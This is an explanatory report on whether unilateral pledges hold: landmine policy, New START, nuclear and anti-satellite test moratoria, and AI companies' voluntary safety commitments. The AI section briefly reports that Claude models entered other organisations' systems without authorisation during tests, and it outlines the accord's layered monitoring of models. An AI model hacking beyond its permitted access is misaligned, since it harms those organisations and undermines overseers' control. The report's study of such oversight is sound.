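Bidgood and Revill asked when such announcements help revive arms control. They compared Nixon's renunciation and the 1991 initiatives with Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests, which the United States did not join. For each case, they used archives, memoirs and earlier scholarship to examine US-Soviet relations, domestic politics, the state of weapons development and how the leaders communicated. They then traced what followed each announcement.

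Researchers have found that states often act alone because a problem is urgent or because they can't yet agree on joint action. Rivals may doubt such moves, and any response may come years later or take an unexpected form. Who leads a state also affects what it can announce and how others interpret the announcement. Bush had known Gorbachev for years by 1991, while Gorbachev had been in office for only a few months when he announced his moratorium.

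How each leader announced his move may also have affected the response. In 1985 Gorbachev wrote privately to President Ronald Reagan only a day before going public, and American officials dismissed the move as a publicity stunt. In 1991 Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and then telephoned him before going on television. But relations were also much better by 1991, and Bush was offering larger cuts. Bidgood and Revill say they can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

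They also found that such announcements seem more workable once the development or production of a weapon has levelled off. In 1985 the United States was in the middle of a nuclear build-up, while the Soviet one had slowed, so Reagan thought a joint halt to testing would prevent his country from catching up. By 1991 both countries had largely finished modernising.

This finding is in tension with their advice that a state hoping for a response should choose measures that are hard to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to show sincerity. A state sacrifices little by giving up weapons it has finished building or no longer wants. A rival may still welcome the move, because destroying a warhead removes a threat whatever the reason.

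The authors say their three American and Soviet examples limit how far anyone can generalise, and they present their conclusions as hypotheses. Rabia Akhtar, who contributed to the study's annex, argues that these conclusions are harder to apply to India and Pakistan. Unilateral steps there may gain time and make a rival more predictable without ever leading to a treaty. The study mostly examines what an announcement led to, rather than whether its maker kept it when doing so became difficult. American landmine policy is better evidence on that question, because successive presidents disagreed about whether the weapon was still useful.

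### American landmine policy

Anti-personnel landmines explode when a person steps on or near them, and they can kill civilians for decades after a war. Most countries have joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans them. The United States has not, partly because its commanders wanted mines to defend South Korea, and its presidents have instead made their own rules on mines.

In 1998 President Bill Clinton said that the United States would join the Mine Ban Treaty by 2006 if it found suitable alternatives to anti-personnel mines. President George W. Bush dropped that goal in 2004. He promised to stop using mines that remain active indefinitely, but kept those that destroy or deactivate themselves. In 2014 President Barack Obama ruled out using any anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Donald Trump's administration lifted that restriction in January 2020, and Joe Biden's restored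 it in June 2022.

All these policy changes were made openly. The military had reasons to want the option back, but it had no occasion to use mines on a large scale under Obama or Biden, and had last done so in the Gulf War of 1991. The pledge not to use them therefore went largely untested until the next president removed it.

Biden's policy barred the United States from transferring anti-personnel mines to other countries, except for purposes such as clearing or destroying them. In November 2024, with Russian troops advancing, Biden approved a shipment of mines to Ukraine. American officials stressed that the mines would become inactive after a limited time and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. Both conditions reduced the danger to civilians, but the policy made no exception for either. The administration announced the shipment without withdrawing the policy,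 so it openly breached its own pledge.

Mines leave physical evidence, so deminers, journalists and local people can often find out whether an army has used them. But outsiders can't easily check whether the United States has stopped buying mines or destroyed the ones it promised to destroy. The pledges did not bind rivals, and Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine.

In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to end Biden's policy and draft a new one without the geographic limit. The United States no longer promises to keep anti-personnel mines out of conflicts beyond Korea. The policy changed direction four times in just over eleven years, which suggests that an ally or an aid agency could rely on such a promise for about as long as the president who made it stayed in office.

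### Russia's offer to keep New START's limits

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning long-range warheads ready for use. It also provided for inspections and data exchanges. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the limits.

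The New START treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe its main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. President Trump told reporters that this sounded like a good idea, but his administration never formally accepted the offer.

The United States and Russia briefly seemed to have reached a smaller understanding. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast episode recorded just after the treaty expired, two arms-control specialists discussed a press report about talks in Abu Dhabi. American envoys had reportedly made a handshake deal with Russia to stay within the treaty's limits for six months while the two countries discussed a new one. Meanwhile, Trump publicly called New START badly negotiated and said he wanted a better agreement.

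Jeffrey Lewis doubted that the handshake agreement would restrain anyone, since it included no inspections or agreed definitions. He explained that the US Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to comply with the treaty, apparently reversibly. Reopening them on all 14 submarines would make room for 56 more missiles. The navy could also put more warheads on the missiles it already carried, and Russia could not reliably count the warheads.

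Two governments that merely promise to respect "the limits", without defining them, can also disagree about which weapons those limits include. In December 2025 Russia announced that its Oreshnik missile was on combat duty in Belarus. Lewis thinks this violated New START, which was still in force, but Russia treats the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, a type the treaty did not cover.

The plan for a better agreement made little progress. By August, six months after the treaty expired, Washington still wanted a deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). An unnamed source told the Russian newspaper that the United States and Russia were not discussing the matter and that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives. The six-month handshake deal, if it ever existed, would also have expired by then.

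Russian officials blame the United States for wanting to enlarge its arsenal. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, said that Washington had ignored a constructive offer. He also claimed, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Гатилов* (2026), that the United States had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads onto existing missiles and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. But he acknowledged that it had not officially announced any increase in warheads. Gatilov was defending his own government, but Lewis had also seen signs in February that the United States might load more warheads. Many people in Washington argue that China's growing arsenal makes the old limits too low.

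Russia's record gave American officials another reason for caution. In 2019, after the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Putin said that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States had accused Russia of already violating the treaty with the 9M729 missile, which was its reason for leaving, and it showed no interest in discussing Putin's offer until early 2022. Russia formally ended its moratorium in August 2025, a month before Putin made his New START offer.

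Dmitry Stefanovich argues in an annex to the study by Bidgood and Revill that the missile moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe, because Russia deployed no significant number of such missiles while it lasted. He also reports the objection that Russia may have been unable to build many of them. If so, the moratorium was untested for most of its six years.

Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that the United States and Russia still seemed to be "somewhat informally observing" New START's limits. Neither has since announced exceeding them. That may reflect restraint, but adding warheads also takes time, and either country could have started without telling the other.

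Diplomacy since then has produced mostly statements. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November Russia and its military allies declared their regret that nobody had put the Russian proposal into effect, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). Later that month Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that they needed to reduce nuclear risks, according to another Sputnik article, Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026).

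Putin's offer is untested. It depended on American agreement, which never formally came, and Russia has not publicly had to give up any weapons to honour it. The year he proposed would end in February 2027.

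## Have the moratoria on nuclear and anti-satellite tests held?

A promise to stop nuclear tests is one of the few promises about weapons that rivals can check without anyone's permission, because a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Nobody outside the US Navy, for example, can reliably count the warheads on an American submarine. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing together from 1958 to 1961. The Soviet Union stopped alone from 1985 to 1987, and the five oldest nuclear powers have refrained from testing since the 1990s.

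### Three years without tests, 1958–61

In autumn 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a test ban in Geneva. The two Western governments offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same. The Soviets tested twice more in early November and then stopped as well.

The American pledge ran out on 31 December 1959, after a short extension. Two days earlier, President Dwight Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing but said it would give notice first. The United States still carried out no tests for another 20 months after the pledge ran out.

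The Soviet government had promised in August 1959 not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced it would resume testing. It set off the first bomb on 1 September and more than 50 by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, equal to about 50 million tons of TNT.

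Soviet officials could argue that this was no breach, since France was a Western power and had tested four times. They also announced the change, so "openly revised" is probably the fairest verdict. But a series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet leaders must have decided on it well before the announcement. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks, but its own large atmospheric series did not begin until April 1962.

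By 1961 the moratorium was very weak. The American promise had expired, and the Soviet one depended partly on what France did, so Soviet leaders had an excuse to resume testing once they wanted to.

### Gorbachev stops alone, 1985–87

American officials still remembered 1961 in the 1980s. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow, wrote in his memoirs that many in the Reagan administration were determined "never to be taken in again" by a moratorium without verification.

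On 28 July 1985 Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing, carrying out more than 20 tests over 19 months. Bidgood and Revill recount that Gorbachev still renewed the moratorium several times, the last time in January 1987. It ended after an American test in February 1987.

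Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to keep testing for as long as its security depended on nuclear weapons. Some of his officials also believed that the Soviet Union had run unusually many tests just before it stopped, and so would have lost little by stopping. Others suspected that Gorbachev wanted to hold back the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Their suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper written for the 1986 Reykjavik summit described how limits on testing could reduce American advantages in space weapons.

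The verdict "kept under pressure" fits this moratorium better than most. The Soviet Union may have lost little in the first few months, but it kept refraining from tests while the United States tested about once a month. It ended the moratorium openly, and it had said from the start that a longer halt depended on the United States.

The moratorium did not lead to a joint halt, but it helped revive talks about testing. Reagan had replied to Gorbachev by inviting Soviet experts to measure an explosion in Nevada, an invitation the Soviet news agency dismissed as a distraction. The two countries visited each other's test sites in January 1988 and carried out a joint verification experiment later that year. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions.

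### Why the halt since the 1990s has lasted

The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. Countries began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. Some 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant, but it can take effect only when 44 named countries have done so. Nine of these have not, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

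Countries that have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have some duty not to undermine it, but no one can yet demand the inspections it provides for. Weitz, in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, describes the halt in testing as a set of informal moratoria that each country declared for itself and keeps because the others do. India and Pakistan tested in 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and is the only country to have openly tested this century.

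The halt has lasted partly because the countries with the most advanced weapons had little further need to test. States have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the group's director, Daryl Kimball. The United States uses data from those tests, along with supercomputers and laboratory experiments, to judge whether its old warheads still work. According to CNDP's *US Senate warns of China’s nuclear capabilities hours before Xi-Trump summit*, Senator Jack Reed told a hearing that the heads of the American weapons laboratories had certified for 25 years in a row that they had no technical need to test.

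China has carried out only 45 known tests, against 715 by the Soviet Union. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, China stopped last because its designers were still perfecting a warhead small enough for a road-mobile missile, and it would learn the most if everyone resumed testing. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that American specialists similarly expected other countries to follow a US resumption and catch up.

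So for most of these three decades the American promise was untested, because keeping it required little sacrifice and breaking it would have helped rivals more than the United States. This also explains why the promise survived several changes of president, but the American policy on landmines did not.

### What counts as a test

The five oldest nuclear powers agree that the treaty bans any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. Experts call this the zero-yield standard. The name is slightly misleading because an experiment can release a tiny amount of nuclear energy and still comply.

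When a plutonium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. A single split then leads to an average of k^n splits in the nth round. If k is 0.9, the 50th round averages about 0.005 splits, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.5, the 50th round averages over 600 million, and in a weapon those 50 rounds take less than a millionth of a second.

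A test in which k stays below 1 is subcritical and complies with the standard. American scientists carry out such tests in tunnels at the Nevada National Security Site (NNSS), using chemical explosives to shock plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a reaction. The NNSS described one recent experiment as consistent with both the treaty's standard and the American moratorium.

This definition is precise, but compliance is hard to check from a distance. A test in which k briefly rises just above 1 would break the rule, yet it might release no more energy than a few kilograms of TNT, which is too little for foreign seismometers to detect.

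### How to hear an explosion, and how to muffle one

Larger tests are much easier to detect. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually comes from two masses of rock sliding past each other. The two produce different mixtures of seismic waves, which seismologists use to tell them apart. The treaty organisation also runs stations that detect sound in the air and sea and sample the air for radioactive material. The network's designers wanted it to detect a one-kiloton explosion (1,000 tons of TNT) anywhere on Earth, and Kimball says it works better than they expected.

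Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground motion. A common rule for explosions in hard rock is

magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y),

where Y is the yield in kilotons. It assumes that the bomb is packed tightly against the rock, or "coupled". The shock then crushes and permanently displaces the rock around it, which sends out strong waves.

A country can weaken these waves by exploding the device in a large underground chamber, a technique called decoupling. The energy spreads through the chamber before it reaches the walls, and if the pressure there is low enough, the walls flex and spring back without breaking. Much less of the energy then turns into seismic waves. In 1966 the United States tried this with a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi. The signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been without the cavity, which lowers the magnitude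 by about 1.8.

| Yield (tons of TNT) | Approximate magnitude, coupled | Approximate magnitude, 70 times weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 300 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

These figures are rough, especially for the smallest explosions, and other kinds of rock may muffle less well than salt. Fully decoupling a one-kiloton explosion takes a chamber about 40 to 50 metres across, and the chamber's volume must grow in proportion to the yield. Satellites may detect the excavated rock, and radioactive gas may leak out. But small earthquakes and mining blasts of magnitude 2 or 3 are common, so a muffled test could be mistaken for one.

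### Threats and accusations, 2025–26

At the end of October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. It was unclear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, using many methods that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, and statements by the vice president and the defense secretary did not settle the matter.

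A few days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would be subcritical and that people in Nevada need not worry about a mushroom cloud (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). The United States was already carrying out such experiments, so on this reading the order changed little. But Trump did not withdraw his words, and Russia also threatened to resume testing. In August 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could set off others and start an arms race (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

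Trump had justified his order by saying that other countries were testing. In February 2026 an American official gave some detail, telling the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests and had prepared for others with yields "in the hundreds of tons". Washington had not directly accused China of violating the CTBT before, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In 2019 it had said only that China had "probably carried out" tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons.

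The evidence officials made public was one small tremor, a magnitude 2.75 event at China's Lop Nur test site that a station in Kazakhstan recorded on 22 June 2020, according to the Korean outlet fnnews (2026). Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, said it looked like a single explosion and unlike mining. The Star Tribune quoted him calling it "a probable explosion" and reported his complaint that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and an excuse for resuming American tests (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*).

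By the rule above, an event of magnitude 2.75 could be a coupled explosion of about five tons. It could also be a 300-ton explosion in a chamber that made the signal about 20 times weaker, which would fit the American account. The magnitude alone can't show which of these happened, or whether the explosion was nuclear. Kimball says data from the treaty's network and other civilian stations are inconclusive. If the United States is right, China breached its moratorium, but nobody outside the two governments can tell from the public evidence.

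Better evidence would probably have to come from the test sites. In April Yeaw said the United States had given Russia and China detailed proposals on several matters, including testing. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports that diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed. American and Chinese officials have also talked confidentially on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans pressed the Chinese about the alleged tests and the Chinese denied them, according to Govorit Moskva's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The two governments were discussing ways to reduce risks and verify each other's conduct, and planned another round of talks in October. No arms-control agreement was in prospect.

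China first suggested that it and the United States visit each other's nuclear sites, and the two sides have discussed visits to American weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which cited CNN. Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration has since been pushing for such visits. The Chinese news site Guancha added that the officials had also discussed test sites, but that the contacts were informal and Reuters could not confirm them.

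The idea has precedents besides the Soviet-American visits of 1988. After contacts began in the late 1970s, a Chinese nuclear physicist arranged for American weapons scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including Lop Nur, according to the American Foreign Service Association's *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy*. A laboratory tour would not settle what happened in 2020. Instruments next to a tunnel during an experiment could reveal more, because they could detect radiation from a chain reaction too small to shake the ground. In 2005, arms-control groups proposed such measures at test sites, but some governments dismissed them as premature.

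The United States is also trying to get better at detecting muffled nuclear tests from a distance. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to study muffled, or "decoupled", explosions, the type it says China used in 2020. Researchers measured ground motion, sound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled the air for tracers they had placed with the explosives (NNSA, 2026). The agency did not say how large the explosion was. An earlier explosion in the same tunnel complex, in October 2023, used 16.3 metric tons of explosive, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had two more planned for 2026 and 2027. The September explosion did not break the moratorium because it was chemical.

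The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and China had not openly resumed nuclear explosions by early December 2026 and were due to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks. The American moratorium has therefore held for more than a year since Trump's order. But if Wright described the order correctly, the United States has not yet had to give up a test it wanted.

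### The pledge not to blow up satellites

A few countries can destroy a satellite by firing a missile straight at it, and a trial of this is called a direct-ascent anti-satellite test. The United States destroyed satellites this way in 1985 and 2008, China in 2007 and India in 2019. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites, creating more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. In June 2022 the International Space Station had to move to avoid some of them.

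On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile tests. The United States was the first country to promise this, and the State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (Kimball, 2022, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*). Canada followed in May and South Korea in October. By January 2025, 37 other countries had joined, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

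In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine for a resolution calling on all states to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against it, and India was one of nine countries that abstained, as SpaceNews (2023) reported. Russia and China have long preferred a treaty against placing weapons in space. The resolution is not binding, and many more countries voted for it than have made the promise themselves.

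Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles, only the United States has joined the pledge against such tests. The other signatories, such as France, had never carried one out. There is no public evidence that any signatory had a test planned, so it isn't known whether the pledge would stop one that wanted to test. Critics say the pledge doesn't hurt the United States because it already knows its missiles work. The American military supported the pledge because it relies heavily on satellites, and debris endangers its own as much as anyone else's. Signatories can still develop these missiles, fire them without hitting anything, and use them in a war.

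The pledge appears to be intact in 2026. The United States has not announced that it is withdrawing, and no country is publicly known to have carried out a destructive test since Russia's. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Sarah Erickson suggests strengthening the commitments with regular reports, voluntary information exchanges and further UN resolutions.

### Why visible acts are easier to forswear

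A country that blew up a satellite could not keep it secret. Satellites that monitor missile launches would detect the rocket's heat. Radars would detect hundreds of new pieces of debris, whose paths could be traced back to the time and place of the collision. The evidence would also last. China's 2007 test created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later.

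Anti-satellite tests are hard to hide, which makes a promise not to conduct them more believable, because other countries can respond before a cheat has gained much. Large nuclear tests are almost as hard to hide, so governments can give up either kind without worrying much that a rival is secretly testing. They can't be nearly as confident about muffled or very small nuclear tests, even though the treaty that bans large ones bans these too.

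Visibility makes it harder to cheat in secret, but it doesn't stop a state from testing openly. The Soviet Union openly resumed nuclear testing in 1961. Russia, which had made no pledge against anti-satellite tests, conducted one in 2021 that scattered debris across a busy part of space.

Governments may also switch to acts that are harder to detect. A country that has promised not to destroy satellites can still jam their signals or hack their computers, and investigators may struggle to establish who did it. If the American accusation against China is true, China made a similar switch, from nuclear tests that seismologists around the world could recognise to one that caused a single faint tremor.

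## Have AI companies done what they promised governments?

Foreign governments can detect a large nuclear test without anyone's permission, but outsiders usually learn what an AI company does about safety only when the company publishes something. Since 2023 the leading companies have made several joint promises at the invitation of a government or, most recently, a king. They have mostly promised to do things, such as test a model or publish a report, and have rarely promised to refrain from anything.

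### Eight commitments to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The fullest check on whether the companies kept their word is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each.

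| What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 3 |
| Share information about risks with governments and one another | 4 |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 |
| Reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities | 2 |
| Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | 4 |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 7 |
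| Do research on risks to society and empower safety staff | 4 |
| Apply AI to problems such as climate change, and educate workers and the public | 3 |

No commitment required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

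The models covered by the White House commitments depend on the version. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, which brought in companies that were behind the leaders.

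### How a promise becomes a score

In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with product misuse. The text doesn't define "empowering", so Wang and colleagues awarded the point if a company publicly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

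The researchers used what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and product policies, and excluded leaks and press reports. They searched by hand and with an AI search tool. Two of them then independently scored every company, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams because their documents described safety assessments before a launch and teams with the authority to block malicious users. The other 14 companies got zero for this item, including OpenAI, which had the highest total score.

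The researchers scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of them (76%), and vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, earning 8 of a possible 48 points (17%). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points available to each company, Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other 11 companies earned none. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting staff who might steal or leak the weights. Some signatories largely don't develop models, so the commitment may have been a poor fit for them.

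### What a score of 53% measures

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or kept it without publishing the evidence. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting, required publication. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with excellent security might have good reason to keep the details from thieves, but argue that most companies could disclose more without harming themselves, since at least one company had done so for each indicator on model weights.

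The scoring could also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any helpful step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies averaged 92% on helping people recognise AI-made sound and images, but eight of the 16 received full marks even though they made no models that produce either. Without those marks, the average across all the commitments falls from 53% to about 50%.

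The study measures disclosed compliance, and it can't show that the commitments changed what companies did. To show that, researchers would need to know what the companies were doing before July 2023, or what similar companies that never signed did afterwards. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but companies selling models have reason to advertise that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better, which is close to what Downs and colleagues argued about treaties.

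In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. The magazine found progress on red-teaming, labelling AI-made content and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting. Companies are not neutral sources on their own records, but their answers largely agree with the later scores.

Wang and colleagues suggest an easy remedy. Six months after making a commitment, each company could publish a report on what it had done to fulfill each part and whether it would have done the same without the commitment.

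### The Seoul deadline

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 included one easily checked promise, that each company would publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so this required nothing new of them. Google DeepMind had published the first version of its framework four days earlier. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a start-up that joined later, published theirs in the summer of 2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI followed in February 2025, several within days of the summit, and Nvidia published at about the same time.

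This cluster of dates is better evidence that a pledge changed conduct than anything in the White House scores. Six companies that had no framework nine months earlier probably didn't all finish one in the same month by chance. But the dates show an effect only on publication, and a company can publish a framework without changing how it builds models.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to future models. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date and published in August 2025.

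The eight signatories that still had no framework by late 2025 were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The fairest verdict is that all eight broke their promise. Some of them could argue that they owed nothing because they weren't building frontier models. Inflection, for instance, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. But they signed anyway, and the deadline had no exception for companies that had fallen behind. The commitments didn't assign any government to check compliance, so outside groups counted the missing frameworks.

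### Models that came out before their safety reports

The White House signatories also promised to publish a report for every significant new public model release within the commitments' scope, and the Seoul signatories promised similar public reporting. Neither text set a deadline for these reports, and several important models came out weeks or months before their reports did.

| Model | Public release | Safety report |
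|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, in a short version |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

The biggest dispute was over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google introduced it as its most intelligent model and opened it to users of its free app within days. An executive told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card, its usual safety report, because the release was "experimental". The executive said Google had already tested the model for safety, but wanted feedback before making it generally available and would publish the card then. Google published a short card three weeks after the release and added results from tests for dangerous abilities later in April.

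In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay and to Google's failure to say which government bodies had tested the model. They wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers.

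That reply addressed whether Google had tested the model, but the letter was mostly about whether Google had told anyone the results in time. Google has a fair defence under the Seoul text, because the companies promised openness without a deadline. Its defence is weaker under the 2023 White House promise, which covered public releases. Anyone could use this model, even though Google called the release experimental, so Google probably breached that promise for about three weeks.

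OpenAI defended the missing report on GPT-4.1 differently, by saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The White House commitments cover models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", but the White House never clarified whether this meant the frontier of July 2023 or one that moves as models improve. Under the first reading, OpenAI owed a report, because GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4, the best model on the market in July 2023. Under the second, it did not, because it had already released models stronger than GPT-4.1.

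### The White House accord of September 2026

The Trump administration at first dealt with the companies largely in private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in August 2026 to end confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, but kept the rules private. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the companies comply with them.

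Its next agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was public. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, did not sign.

The text takes up about a page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

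1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It also ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

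The signatories had recent reasons to mention hacking. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard to have anyone come and get into such complex models, even though the accord depends on outside auditors.

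The people involved disagreed about how much more was needed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished. The text allows for later laws or regulations. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

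The government did assign some officials to follow up. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head a task force that Trump named the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work in mid-October and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

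On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would have internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. The White House expects the auditors to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). On this timetable, the auditors could start a month before the controls they are supposed to audit are due.

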